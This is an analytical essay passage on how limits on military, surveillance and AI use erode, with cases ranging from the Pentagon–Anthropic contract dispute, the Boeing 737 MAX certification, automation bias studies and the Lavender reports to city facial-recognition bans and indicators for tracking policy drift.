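The Pentagon's case starts from the fact that voters choose and can remove the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, while Anthropic's executives are unelected. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the military said the department would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

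There is also a practical argument for allowing any lawful use. An officer planning an operation can look up the laws of war and the department's own orders, but may not know how a company would interpret "mass surveillance". If suppliers banned different uses, the officer would also need to know which company's model each program relied on. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception. Even if Anthropic always agreed, a commander could not count on getting an answer in time.

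Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical" supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This argument is serious when a military has only one usable model, because the supplier's limits then bind the whole force much as a law would, although no legislature passed them.

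Amodei replied that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use, "not operational decision-making", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. It defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, a judgment a manufacturer is well placed to make about its own product. A crane maker may likewise refuse to approve a crane for lifting people, even where the law would allow it. But if a later model passed demanding reliability tests, Anthropic would have to drop the limit or find another reason for it.

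Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. Amodei wrote that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies, for example, have bought people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to combine one person's purchased records into a profile. A million profiles would take eight million hours, a year's work for about 4,000 analysts. Until recently, the amount of work required protected most people, so Congress had little reason to write a rule. An AI model could do that work without changing whether each profile is legal, just as new software made profiling practical in the earlier library example.

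The meaning of "lawful" can also broaden, as the meaning of "relevant" did in the phone records program. That program ran for nine years before an appeals court rejected the government's reading of "relevant". During that time, a supplier bound by an "any lawful use" clause would have had no contractual reason to refuse to help with the program.

These are good reasons to update the law, but they do not show that an AI company should write the missing rules. A supplier interprets its own limits, can change them when its business changes, and may forbid something useful to the public. Its contracts are often secret, so voters cannot compare them. But a company that declines to sell a product for some purpose is not making rules for the country, as long as the government can buy elsewhere.

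In a market with several good suppliers, the government can decide what is lawful and each company can decide what it will sell. These principles conflict when the buyer has no alternative, because a supplier's refusal then works like a veto, or when the government punishes a supplier for refusing. By the end of February, the Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI, and Amodei had offered to help with the move to another supplier. The Pentagon therefore had a strong case for finding other suppliers, but a much weaker one for telling its contractors not to do business with Anthropic.

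### Whether the limits eroded

The Pentagon's demand was an open attempt to change Anthropic's two limits on use, rather than norm erosion. Hegseth had authority over the department's contracts, published the directive and gave reasons for it. If Anthropic had accepted, it would have given up the limits deliberately, although under threat. Anthropic kept them, but they no longer apply to the work it wrote them for, because the Pentagon now does that work with other companies' models. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 had a similar result.

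The quieter changes of the two previous years look more like erosion. OpenAI removed its military ban in a rewrite that it described mainly as a clarification. Anthropic agreed in private talks to drop most of its remaining restrictions for the Pentagon, and the public learned how much it had offered only after the dispute began. Both companies had the right to make these changes and could give sensible reasons for them, but they were not very open about them. The industry's position shifted through a series of decisions. At the start of 2024, a leading AI developer's written policy ruled out military use altogether. By February 2026, the Pentagon was treating a supplier's request for two exceptions as an attempt to seize control of its operations.

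It is harder to say how much the Pentagon's dependence on Claude contributed. Michael's account suggests that fear of losing Claude drove the Pentagon's leaders, but he gave it after the ban, when they needed to justify what they had done. The Pentagon also first demanded "all lawful uses" in the fall of 2025, months before the raid on Venezuela alarmed its leaders. Their alarm may explain why they pressed so hard in February, but it cannot explain the original demand.

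## How oversight and human review become a formality

Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare did not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to help choose targets, as long as a person approved each attack. How much such a limit protects anyone depends on what that person does before approving. Other limits depend similarly on a regulator that inspects a product or a board that reviews a program. The paperwork and signatures can continue long after these checks have stopped catching mistakes. Reviewers may come to rely on the people they review, lose the staff or independence they need, or face more cases than they can examine.

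### Boeing and its regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, a single failed sensor triggered flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down, according to Fortune (2020). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, had certified the plane as safe.

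Boeing had been under pressure from a new Airbus model, and modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. Larger engines changed how the 737 handled, and MCAS was supposed to compensate. If regulators accepted the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

At first, MCAS was a minor system that would engage only in the rare case that the nose pitched steeply upward. Boeing then expanded its authority and made it depend on one sensor. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that in the original safety analysis, MCAS could move the plane's horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. The version that went into service could repeatedly move it by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. As Barkett and colleagues point out, each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable. NASA had accepted O-ring damage in similar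 steps.

The FAA was badly placed to notice, because Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification work. Delegation is practical, since a regulator would need an enormous staff to know every aircraft as well as its manufacturer does. Delegation had also gone well for decades, so trust gradually replaced independent checks.

Boeing also influenced what the FAA looked at. House investigators, quoted by Good Morning America, found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny of it. Yet in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and concluded that this could be catastrophic. FAA managers also overruled some of the agency's own specialists who objected during certification, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams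 Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

The House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). FAA head Stephen Dickson had told the committee that the certification system was not broken, though it could improve. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, objected that the plane had complied with the rules and was still unsafe.

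The same system of delegation had certified many safe aircraft, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. A regulator that cannot redo a company's work can still decide for itself which parts to examine closely. The FAA partly gave up that choice when it relied on Boeing's classification of MCAS.

Barkett and colleagues see a similar problem in AI, where people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them, so outside evaluators fall further behind each year. They suggest a body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Such a body would need funding from someone other than the developers, and access to the models that does not depend on the developers' cooperation.

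### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board showed what an independent reviewer can do in 2014, when its majority found that the NSA's phone program was unlawful and had achieved little. By law, the board has five members from both parties, and the Senate confirms them to six-year terms.

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed Democratic members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. When they did not, the White House dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The third Democrat, chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, was already due to leave. That left only the Republican Beth Williams. Without a quorum, the board could not open or close projects, though its staff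 could continue work it had already approved, according to The Record.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their removal was unlawful and ordered their reinstatement, but an appeals court suspended that order in July. According to D.C. Circuit (2025), the dispute is over whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove board members. The appeals court later postponed the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

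That ruling, on June 29, 2026, favored the president, who may now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will (DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026)). The privacy board analyzes and reports on counterterrorism policy but doesn't regulate anyone, so there is some room to argue that the ruling doesn't cover its members. In November, James (2026) was still urging the appeals court to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

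Meanwhile the board's staff kept publishing, and in April 2026, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702, they issued a report that largely praised the program. Civil liberties groups questioned the report's validity, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), but supporters of the program found it useful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) calls the report's conclusions a strong case for renewal. Glenn Gerstell, the former NSA lawyer, cited the report to CyberScoop as one of several reviews confirming that the FBI had greatly reduced its searches for Americans. He added that the staff had wondered whether the reduction had gone too far.

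The report may well be right. The government's published statistics also show the fall in searches, and the full board found Section 702 valuable in 2014. But the board's review of the phone program that year included two published dissents, so readers could compare the arguments. A one-member board cannot produce a dissent, and its member knows that the president has dismissed two colleagues. Anyone who cites the report as the board's judgment is relying on a reputation the board earned when it had several members who could dissent.

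### The Pentagon's civilian harm offices

Congress can also require an office without ensuring that it has enough staff to do its job. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths in its operations, with 133 actions to complete by the fall of 2025. The Pentagon placed specialists in the regional commands to study where civilians lived and worked and to challenge doubtful strikes. It also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires it to operate.

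The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Progress had been slow even before the change of government. The committee in charge did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and it had no reliable way to track progress.

Shortly after taking office in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked 11 commands whether to cut the military's civilian-protection program. Nine preferred to cut 65% of the staff and keep the program working, and two wanted to keep all of it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, argued that a smaller program would make its forces more likely to misidentify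 targets.

The cuts went much deeper than the commanders had wanted. Staff across the military fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, but kept one. The center shrank from 40 people to nine, and the Army stopped paying for a database that would have recorded reports of civilian harm.

The Pentagon could not formally close the center without Congress's approval (Stars and Stripes, 2025). In May 2025 it asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the center, but it made most of the cuts without waiting for a repeal. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on the program's future. Wes Bryant, a former official at the center, told The Intercept (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026) that officials had kept "a thread of the program"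 mostly so they could say they were obeying the law. Bryant has reason to be angry because the Pentagon forced him out, but a serving official agreed with him.

The remaining staff could not keep up with the war against Iran. In May 2026, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions, the head of Central Command knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, although the monitoring group Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. On the first day of the war, an American strike on a school in Minab had killed more than 100 children. Early accounts blamed outdated intelligence, an error the specialists were supposed to catch, but there is no public evidence that a full staff would have prevented the strike. One defense official thought Hegseth's team would have ignored even a fully staffed center.

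The deaths increased pressure to restore the program. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. But his office told the inspector general that it saw no need for a plan to comply with the law. In September the United States stayed away from a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

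The center had been developing an AI assistant to analyze information about civilians near military operations. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time to produce an assessment by 97%, which would turn a ten-hour job into an 18-minute one. That could greatly help nine people, if someone still checks that the assessments are right.

### More cases than anyone can read

A reviewer who has 20 cases to decide in an eight-hour day can spend 24 minutes on each, enough to read a file and call someone with a question. With 1,000 cases, the reviewer has 28.8 seconds for each, even without breaks. The institution would need 50 reviewers to keep giving every case 24 minutes. If a manager installs software that finds 50 times as many cases but hires nobody, the written procedure stays the same, but the reviewer has almost no time to read files or make calls.

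Reviewers short of time have to rely on the software's recommendation. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without properly checking them against other evidence. People can also miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 breast scans into standard categories of cancer risk, and for each one showed them a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

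| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little reason to employ experienced radiologists. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time. That group had only five members, so its figure is rough.

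People trained to use AI may still follow its bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received only sound advice.

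Both experiments contained far more errors than a good system would make, so they could exaggerate the harm in ordinary work, where most advice is right and following it usually helps. But people who see an error only once in 1,000 cases may be less alert to it than these doctors were.

### The Lavender reports

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of an AI system called Lavender. The officers said it rated the people of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The army checked a sample of several hundred and found the system about 90% accurate. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

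One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and called the human role "a stamp of approval". If the 90% figure held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male could catch only the mistakes that involved women, so it would miss a male relative or a man with a similar name who had been mistaken for a militant.

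Workload alone does not explain such a short review. The officer recalled handling dozens of targets a day, and 60 targets at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes. Even with many other duties, the officer probably had time for longer reviews. The sources also described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets, and said the army had already decided to accept the known error rate for low-ranking militants. Careful review would mostly have slowed down a process that commanders wanted to speed up.

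The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The officers who gave the other account were anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the records. The two accounts conflict less than they appear, because an army can require independent verification in its written procedures while officers spend 20 seconds on it. Logs of what the officers opened before approving each strike would help show how much they checked.

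### Nominal review and justified trust

*Nominal human review* is human approval that is still part of the procedure but no longer has a real chance of changing the outcome. If the officers' account is accurate, the Lavender approvals come close to this, because almost nothing an officer could notice in 20 seconds would have removed a man from the list.

A reviewer who quickly approves almost every result may still be checking them. Suppose the hospital's scan-reading software is right about 990 of every 1,000 scans. One radiologist approves every result, and another examines them and rejects eight of the ten mistakes. Their approval rates are 100% and 99.2%, so a manager who looks only at those rates could easily think they are equally careful. To tell them apart, the hospital has to find out which results were wrong, for example by having other doctors read a random sample without seeing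 the software's answer.

Trust in the software is justified if someone independent has measured its accuracy on cases like the current ones, and keeps measuring as the software and the patients change. The acceptable error rate also depends on how much harm an error would do. A 10% error rate may be fine for software that decides which scans a doctor reads first, because the doctor still reads the rest. The same rate is much more serious when nobody can reverse the decision.

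A radiologist's review adds something only if the radiologist has the scan itself as well as the software's output, enough time to look at it, and the authority to disagree without being punished for slowing things down. Review can also do harm, since a radiologist who overrules accurate software on a hunch makes the results worse.

If the software is more reliable on its own, the hospital can say so, publish the evidence and stop requiring a signature. That would be a deliberate change, and patients could object to it. If the hospital kept the signature but gave the radiologist 20 seconds a scan, patients would believe that a doctor had checked their scans, and the radiologist would take the blame for mistakes that nobody had time to find.

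## Does dependence cause the erosion?

In most of these cases, an institution relied on a tool and its limits on using the tool weakened. The hospital example gives one reason to think the reliance caused the weakening, since a dependent institution loses more by refusing. But limits also weaken for other reasons, and sometimes an institution comes to depend on a tool only after the limit has weakened.

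### Four rival explanations

A sudden threat may convince people that a limit has become too dangerous to keep. New leaders who never wanted the limit may take over. An institution may learn that the limit was a mistake. Or the people bound by the limit may never have accepted it, so there was little to erode. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When the limit should weaken | How openly | Who should push for it |
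|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Gradually, as reliance grows, even in calm periods | Often quietly, through readings and exceptions | People who use the tool every day |
| Sudden threat | Soon after an attack or a crime wave, with some tightening once the danger fades | Openly or secretly, but always citing the threat | Leaders and security officials |
| New leaders | Within months of their arrival | Usually openly, as their policy | The leaders, sometimes against their staff's advice |
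| Honest learning | After new evidence, and in either direction | Openly, since the evidence is the argument | People who study the results, including some with no stake in the tool |
| Never accepted | From the start, before anyone relies on the tool | Quietly, by evasion | The people the limit was supposed to bind |

The surveillance program of October 2001 fits the threat explanation, because the NSA could not have depended on bulk phone records before it had any. The threat explains the program's later years less well. A mistaken belief that the NSA depended on the records probably sustained the program then, since the agency lost little when bulk collection ended.

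New leaders explain much of the history of drone policy. Trump, in both terms, and Biden changed the strike rules within a year of taking office. Dependence should produce steady pressure toward looser rules, but presidents tightened them in 2013 and 2022 while keeping the drones. A change of leaders doesn't by itself explain why nobody stopped the new leaders, however. Hinterleitner and Sager (2022) raise the same question in *Political challengers and norm erosion in advanced democracies* about politicians who break norms even though a powerful establishment could penalize them.

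It is harder to tell whether dependence caused the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The same defense secretary was in office when the department signed its 2025 agreement under Anthropic's limits and when it demanded their removal, so a change of leaders cannot explain the timing. Growing reliance might explain it, since the demand came while the two sides were discussing a wider rollout of Claude. But the Pentagon kept seeking the same terms from every supplier after it had found replacements for Claude, so fear of losing Claude was not its only motive.

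When OpenAI dropped its broad ban on military use, it described the change mainly as a clarification. The company may have learned that the ban was too strict, but if so, it could have said that.

The limits on San Diego's streetlight cameras and on Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's services did little to constrain the people using the tools. San Diego detectives requested their first recording before they relied on the cameras at all, and no one had asked the police to accept a limit. Unit 8200 appears to have planned its archive of Palestinians' calls from the beginning, despite the terms set by Microsoft, which cut off services to the unit in 2025.

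Dependence thus explains few of the first departures from the limits. It better explains what came afterward, when San Diego's police were willing to pay millions to keep cameras they had managed without two years earlier. The explanations can also work in sequence. A threat starts a new use, people build their routines around it, and the routines outlast the threat. The weakened limit then causes the dependence, which in turn keeps the limit weak, so finding both together is little evidence of which came first.

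### Three limits in the Second World War

Comparing several limits that faced the same danger at the same time would help show whether dependence causes the erosion. In *Which norms matter*, Legro (1997) did this for three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrain between the world wars. He judged each norm's strength by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and withstood challenges, and how widely governments accepted it.

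| Limit | Strength before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines may not sink merchant ships without first getting the people aboard to safety | Strongest, with a detailed rule in a 1936 protocol that Germany had joined | Germany dropped it in stages within months |
| No use of chemical weapons | In between, with a 1925 treaty that the United States and Japan had not ratified | It held between Germany and Britain for the whole war, though both had stocks of gas |
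| No bombing of civilians | Weakest, with no binding treaty | Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities, then gave up the restraint in 1940 |

Legro found that each military organization's culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how it ought to fight, predicted the outcome better than the strength of the norm did. The submarine rule was the strongest norm, yet it broke down first. The German navy's submarine officers had prepared for a war on merchant shipping. Britain's air force had built its identity around the bomber. The German army believed in fast attacks, and gas would have slowed its own troops down.

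Britain's navy is an especially informative case because it regarded submarines as helpers for its battleships. It kept to the submarine rule months longer than Germany did. Another possible explanation for this difference is that Britain relied more on imports than Germany did, so Germany had more to gain from using submarines to sink merchant ships.

Fear of retaliation complicates the chemical weapons case in a similar way, because each side knew the other could respond to gas with gas. But each side could also retaliate for bombing, and this did not prevent the bombing of cities.

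The American navy fits the argument less well. It too had planned around battleships, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japan within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor. The raid had crippled much of its battle fleet, and submarines were among the few weapons it could send against Japan at once, so the order seems to reflect sudden need more than culture.

Legro's comparison seriously weakens the idea that a threat is enough to explain which limits fail. The war threatened all three limits, and the same governments made decisions about each, but the results differed. The comparison supports dependence as an explanation only indirectly. An army that has trained and equipped itself around a weapon would find it hard to give up, which is dependence as defined here. But culture can also lead officers to neglect a weapon that would help them, or to cling to one that does not. Legro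 measured something closer to what an organization believes it needs than to dependence.

### Cities that banned facial recognition

American cities offer a more recent comparison, because some banned police use of facial recognition before their police came to rely on it and others did so afterward.

New Orleans belongs to the second group. Its council banned facial recognition in 2020 after the police department admitted hiding its use for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group that campaigned to keep the ban. Virginia legislators also drafted their 2021 ban on use by local police after covert use, according to CPO Magazine. Police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach had used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, without city leaders' knowledge.

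Both bans were short-lived. In July 2022, a year after approving its ban, Virginia replaced it with conditional permission. That same month the New Orleans council, which had passed its ban 6–1, voted 4–2 to let officers request searches in violent crime investigations if a superior approved (CPO Magazine; Metz, *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure*).

San Francisco banned police use of the technology in 2019 and Boston did in 2020, when both police departments said they were not using it. Both bans were still in force when New Orleans and Virginia relaxed theirs, which had followed years of police use. The bans adopted before police were using the technology lasted longer, as we would expect if dependence erodes limits.

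Four places cannot establish much, however, and the rival explanations fit New Orleans at least as well as dependence does. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the reversals to crime and to increased lobbying by the technology's developers. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), and the police superintendent argued that officers needed the technology to solve those cases. Murders rose across the country in 2020, including in cities that kept their bans, which is some evidence against crime being the whole explanation. But New Orleans had a much worse murder problem than Boston or San Francisco.

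The police in New Orleans had also never agreed to the limit. They had concealed their use of facial recognition, and the council imposed the ban in response. This is a reason for caution about other departments' assurances too, since New Orleans would once have counted as a city whose police did not use the technology.

Police may also have other ways to get the same information under a ban. The Markup's *police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) points out that officers may receive tips from private businesses that run their own searches. Home Depot, Walmart and Rite Aid had all used or tested the technology in their stores. A department that gets enough of these tips has less reason to fight a ban, so a ban may survive partly because the police lose so little information under it.

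The 2022 vote in New Orleans was a deliberate revision, with a public debate and written conditions. Later developments look more like erosion. The 2022 rule let an officer request a search in a particular case, but by 2025 police had been receiving live alerts from a privately run network of cameras that scanned the faces of passersby. *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (Lartey, 2025) discusses this practice alongside other new uses of AI in policing. A proposed ordinance would then have permitted live scanning. EPIC objected that New Orleans would become the first major American city to allow it explicitly. Dependence may have played a larger part here than in 2022, because officers were already using the alerts when the ordinance was proposed.

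San Diego is a counterexample. Its police already used Flock's automated license plate readers, and in mid-2026 a majority of the city council voted to continue the contract. Five months later the council voted unanimously to end it, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), although the police still relied on the readers. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) reports that several council members changed their minds as concern grew about privacy and abuse by law enforcement. The council members did not depend on the readers themselves, which probably made it easier for them to end the contract.

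### When a challenge weakens a norm

Scholars of international relations have studied norms between states more systematically than anyone has studied usage policies. They disagree about whether challenging a norm weakens it. Panke and Petersohn (2012) argued that norms begin to erode when states break them and go unpunished. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) summarizes that view and argues instead that the effect depends on what the challengers dispute.

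In a dispute about *application*, people disagree about whether a norm covers a situation and what it requires there. When a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008, the military government turned away foreign help. France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the "responsibility to protect", a commitment governments had made at the United Nations in 2005 to shield people from genocide and similar crimes. Other governments rejected this reading. The dispute made the norm more precise by making clear that it does not ordinarily cover natural disasters.

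In a dispute about *validity*, people disagree over whether anyone should have to follow the norm at all. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example is the ban on commercial whaling, which the International Whaling Commission passed in 1982. By the end of the decade no country hunted whales commercially, partly because the United States threatened sanctions. The argument later shifted from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Japan in 2019.

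Whaling does not fit the dependence explanation well. Most large-scale Antarctic whaling had stopped being profitable before the ban, which helps to explain why so many countries could accept it. But the countries that later challenged the ban had small whaling industries that they could have done without. They objected to the rule and to the body that made it. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found something similar in their four modern cases, where disputes turned to the norm's validity when states came to see international institutions' procedures as unfair. In their two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

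When the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use", it was disputing the validity of the supplier's limits, because it denied that a supplier should restrict lawful uses at all. The government's argument that every phone record was "relevant" to a terrorism investigation was formally a dispute about application, the supposedly healthy kind, but it left the limit with no practical effect. Kouchner's reading failed because other governments heard it and objected, whereas hardly anyone could object to the reading of "relevant" because it was secret. Disputes about application seem to strengthen a norm only if its defenders can take part.

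A limit's wording also affects how it erodes. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six case studies to examine what happens when challengers are stronger than a norm's defenders. A precise norm in changing surroundings tends to disappear because people can't reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a narrower scope. OpenAI's flat ban on "military and warfare" uses disappeared from its policy, as this account would predict. A vaguely worded limit may therefore remain in a policy while covering less and less.

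Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that norms can survive a great deal of violation, and that what looks like death is usually modification or replacement. They dispute Panke and Petersohn's claim that the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare died. The Nuremberg tribunal's judgment gives them some support, because judges would not have applied a rule they considered dead. The tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 protocol, although it did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in similar ways.

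A limit that people still profess can fail to protect anyone for years. Petersohn, in *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force*, describes how governments and companies have increasingly traded combat services since 2013, though the norm against mercenaries has not been revised. Once someone has broken the norm, everyone involved has an interest in appearing to comply. Whether a norm has eroded therefore depends heavily on whether one looks at its text, at what people say about it or at what they do. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, note that such differences have often led researchers to competing conclusions.

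### How far the evidence goes

The evidence suggests that once people have started a new use, relying on it makes them slower to give it up and readier to accept the next one. Often it was enough that they believed they depended on it, whether or not they did. This evidence consists mostly of the order of events in a few cases and a plausible mechanism. Limits can also fail without dependence, since the United States did not need to bomb smugglers' boats and Japan did not need to hunt whales. They can also hold despite dependence, as San Diego's council showed with the plate readers.

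The choice of cases probably makes dependence look more important than it is. Journalists, courts and historians pay attention when a limit fails. If a police chief turns down a detective's request and the department carries on as before, nobody writes a report about it. Hundreds of institutions could rely heavily on a tool and still keep to the limits on its use, and we would hear almost nothing about them. *Barkett and colleagues* had the same difficulty with their three disasters. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015) criticizes research on international norms for a related case selection bias, because it has concentrated on people who promote new norms and neglected those who defend the old ones.

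Legro's study is valuable partly because it includes a limit that held. Facial recognition would allow a larger test of the same kind. A researcher could list every American city that considered a ban, including those that rejected one, and use purchase records and search logs to find out how much the police had used the technology before the vote. The researcher would then follow the cities for ten years, recording crime rates and changes of mayor. If bans failed more often in cities where police had relied on the tool than in cities with similar crime and politics where they had not, the claim that dependence erodes limits would have much better support than it has now.

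## Early indicators that limits on AI use are drifting

An agency can check whether its own limits on AI are weakening, without waiting ten years for a study of cities, by watching for the steps that have weakened limits before, such as the unannounced rewording of a rule or a growing number of exceptions. Each step can also have an innocent explanation, so spotting one is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that the limits are eroding.

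### Nine things to track

Some of the steps leave a written record. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use when it rewrote its policy, so changes of wording are worth recording. The drone rules widened through exceptions and the delegation of decisions to field commanders, which suggests tracking the exceptions and the rank of whoever approves them. San Diego's police began using the streetlight cameras before they posted their procedures, which anyone can discover by comparing the dates.

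Other steps show up only in records of daily use. As departures from the limits become normal, reviewers are likely to reject fewer of them, and as human review becomes a formality, they are likely to spend less time on each case. As dependence grows, an institution will probably need longer to replace the system. Secrecy is also an indicator because it can hide all the others.

| Indicator | Where to find it | Worrying direction | Likely false alarm |
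|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy wording:** changes to a limit's text, its definitions or the official guidance on reading it | Dated copies of the documents | A restriction narrows or disappears without a stated reason | A reorganized text keeps the same rules |
| **Exceptions and waivers:** how many are in force, and for how long | A register of exceptions | More of them, or renewals without new evidence | An office starts recording exceptions it used to grant informally |
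| **Out-of-purpose share:** the percentage of uses outside the stated purpose | Logs that give a reason for each use | Up | Staff describe ordinary uses badly |
| **Refusals and overrides:** the percentage of requests that reviewers reject, and of the system's results that they change | Approval records | Down | Staff have learned what not to ask for, or the system has improved |
| **Time per review:** the median time from opening a case to deciding it | Timestamps | Down | Cases have become simpler |
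| **Level of approval:** the rank of the most junior person who can approve a use | Signatures and delegation orders | Down | Leaders have openly delegated routine cases |
| **Late authorization:** the percentage of uses that someone approved only after they began | Dates of first use and of approval | Up | A real emergency, or slow paperwork |
| **Time to replace:** the months needed to do the permitted work without the system | A trial or a tested exit plan | Up | Staff who like the system exaggerate |
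| **Secrecy:** which of these figures the institution withholds or stops collecting | Earlier publications | Fewer figures | A new security risk, or a late report |

An untested estimate of how long it would take to replace a system is weak evidence. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Claude faster than one contractor's estimate suggested.

The table leaves out the quality of the reasons staff give for an exception. *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (Bate and Lloyd, 2026) points out that AI can instantly produce confident, professional-sounding reasons. If staff use it to draft their justifications, the paperwork could improve while the judgment behind it gets worse. Bate and Lloyd recommend that organizations periodically review decisions shaped by AI in areas such as hiring, though they offer no measurements.

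### Federal inventories and waivers

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses under rules set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. In April 2025 OMB gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The safeguards include testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

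An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver on the second ground is close to a written admission that the agency depends on the AI. The officer cannot delegate the decision and has to recertify each waiver every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required agencies to publish a summary of every waiver by April 3, 2026.

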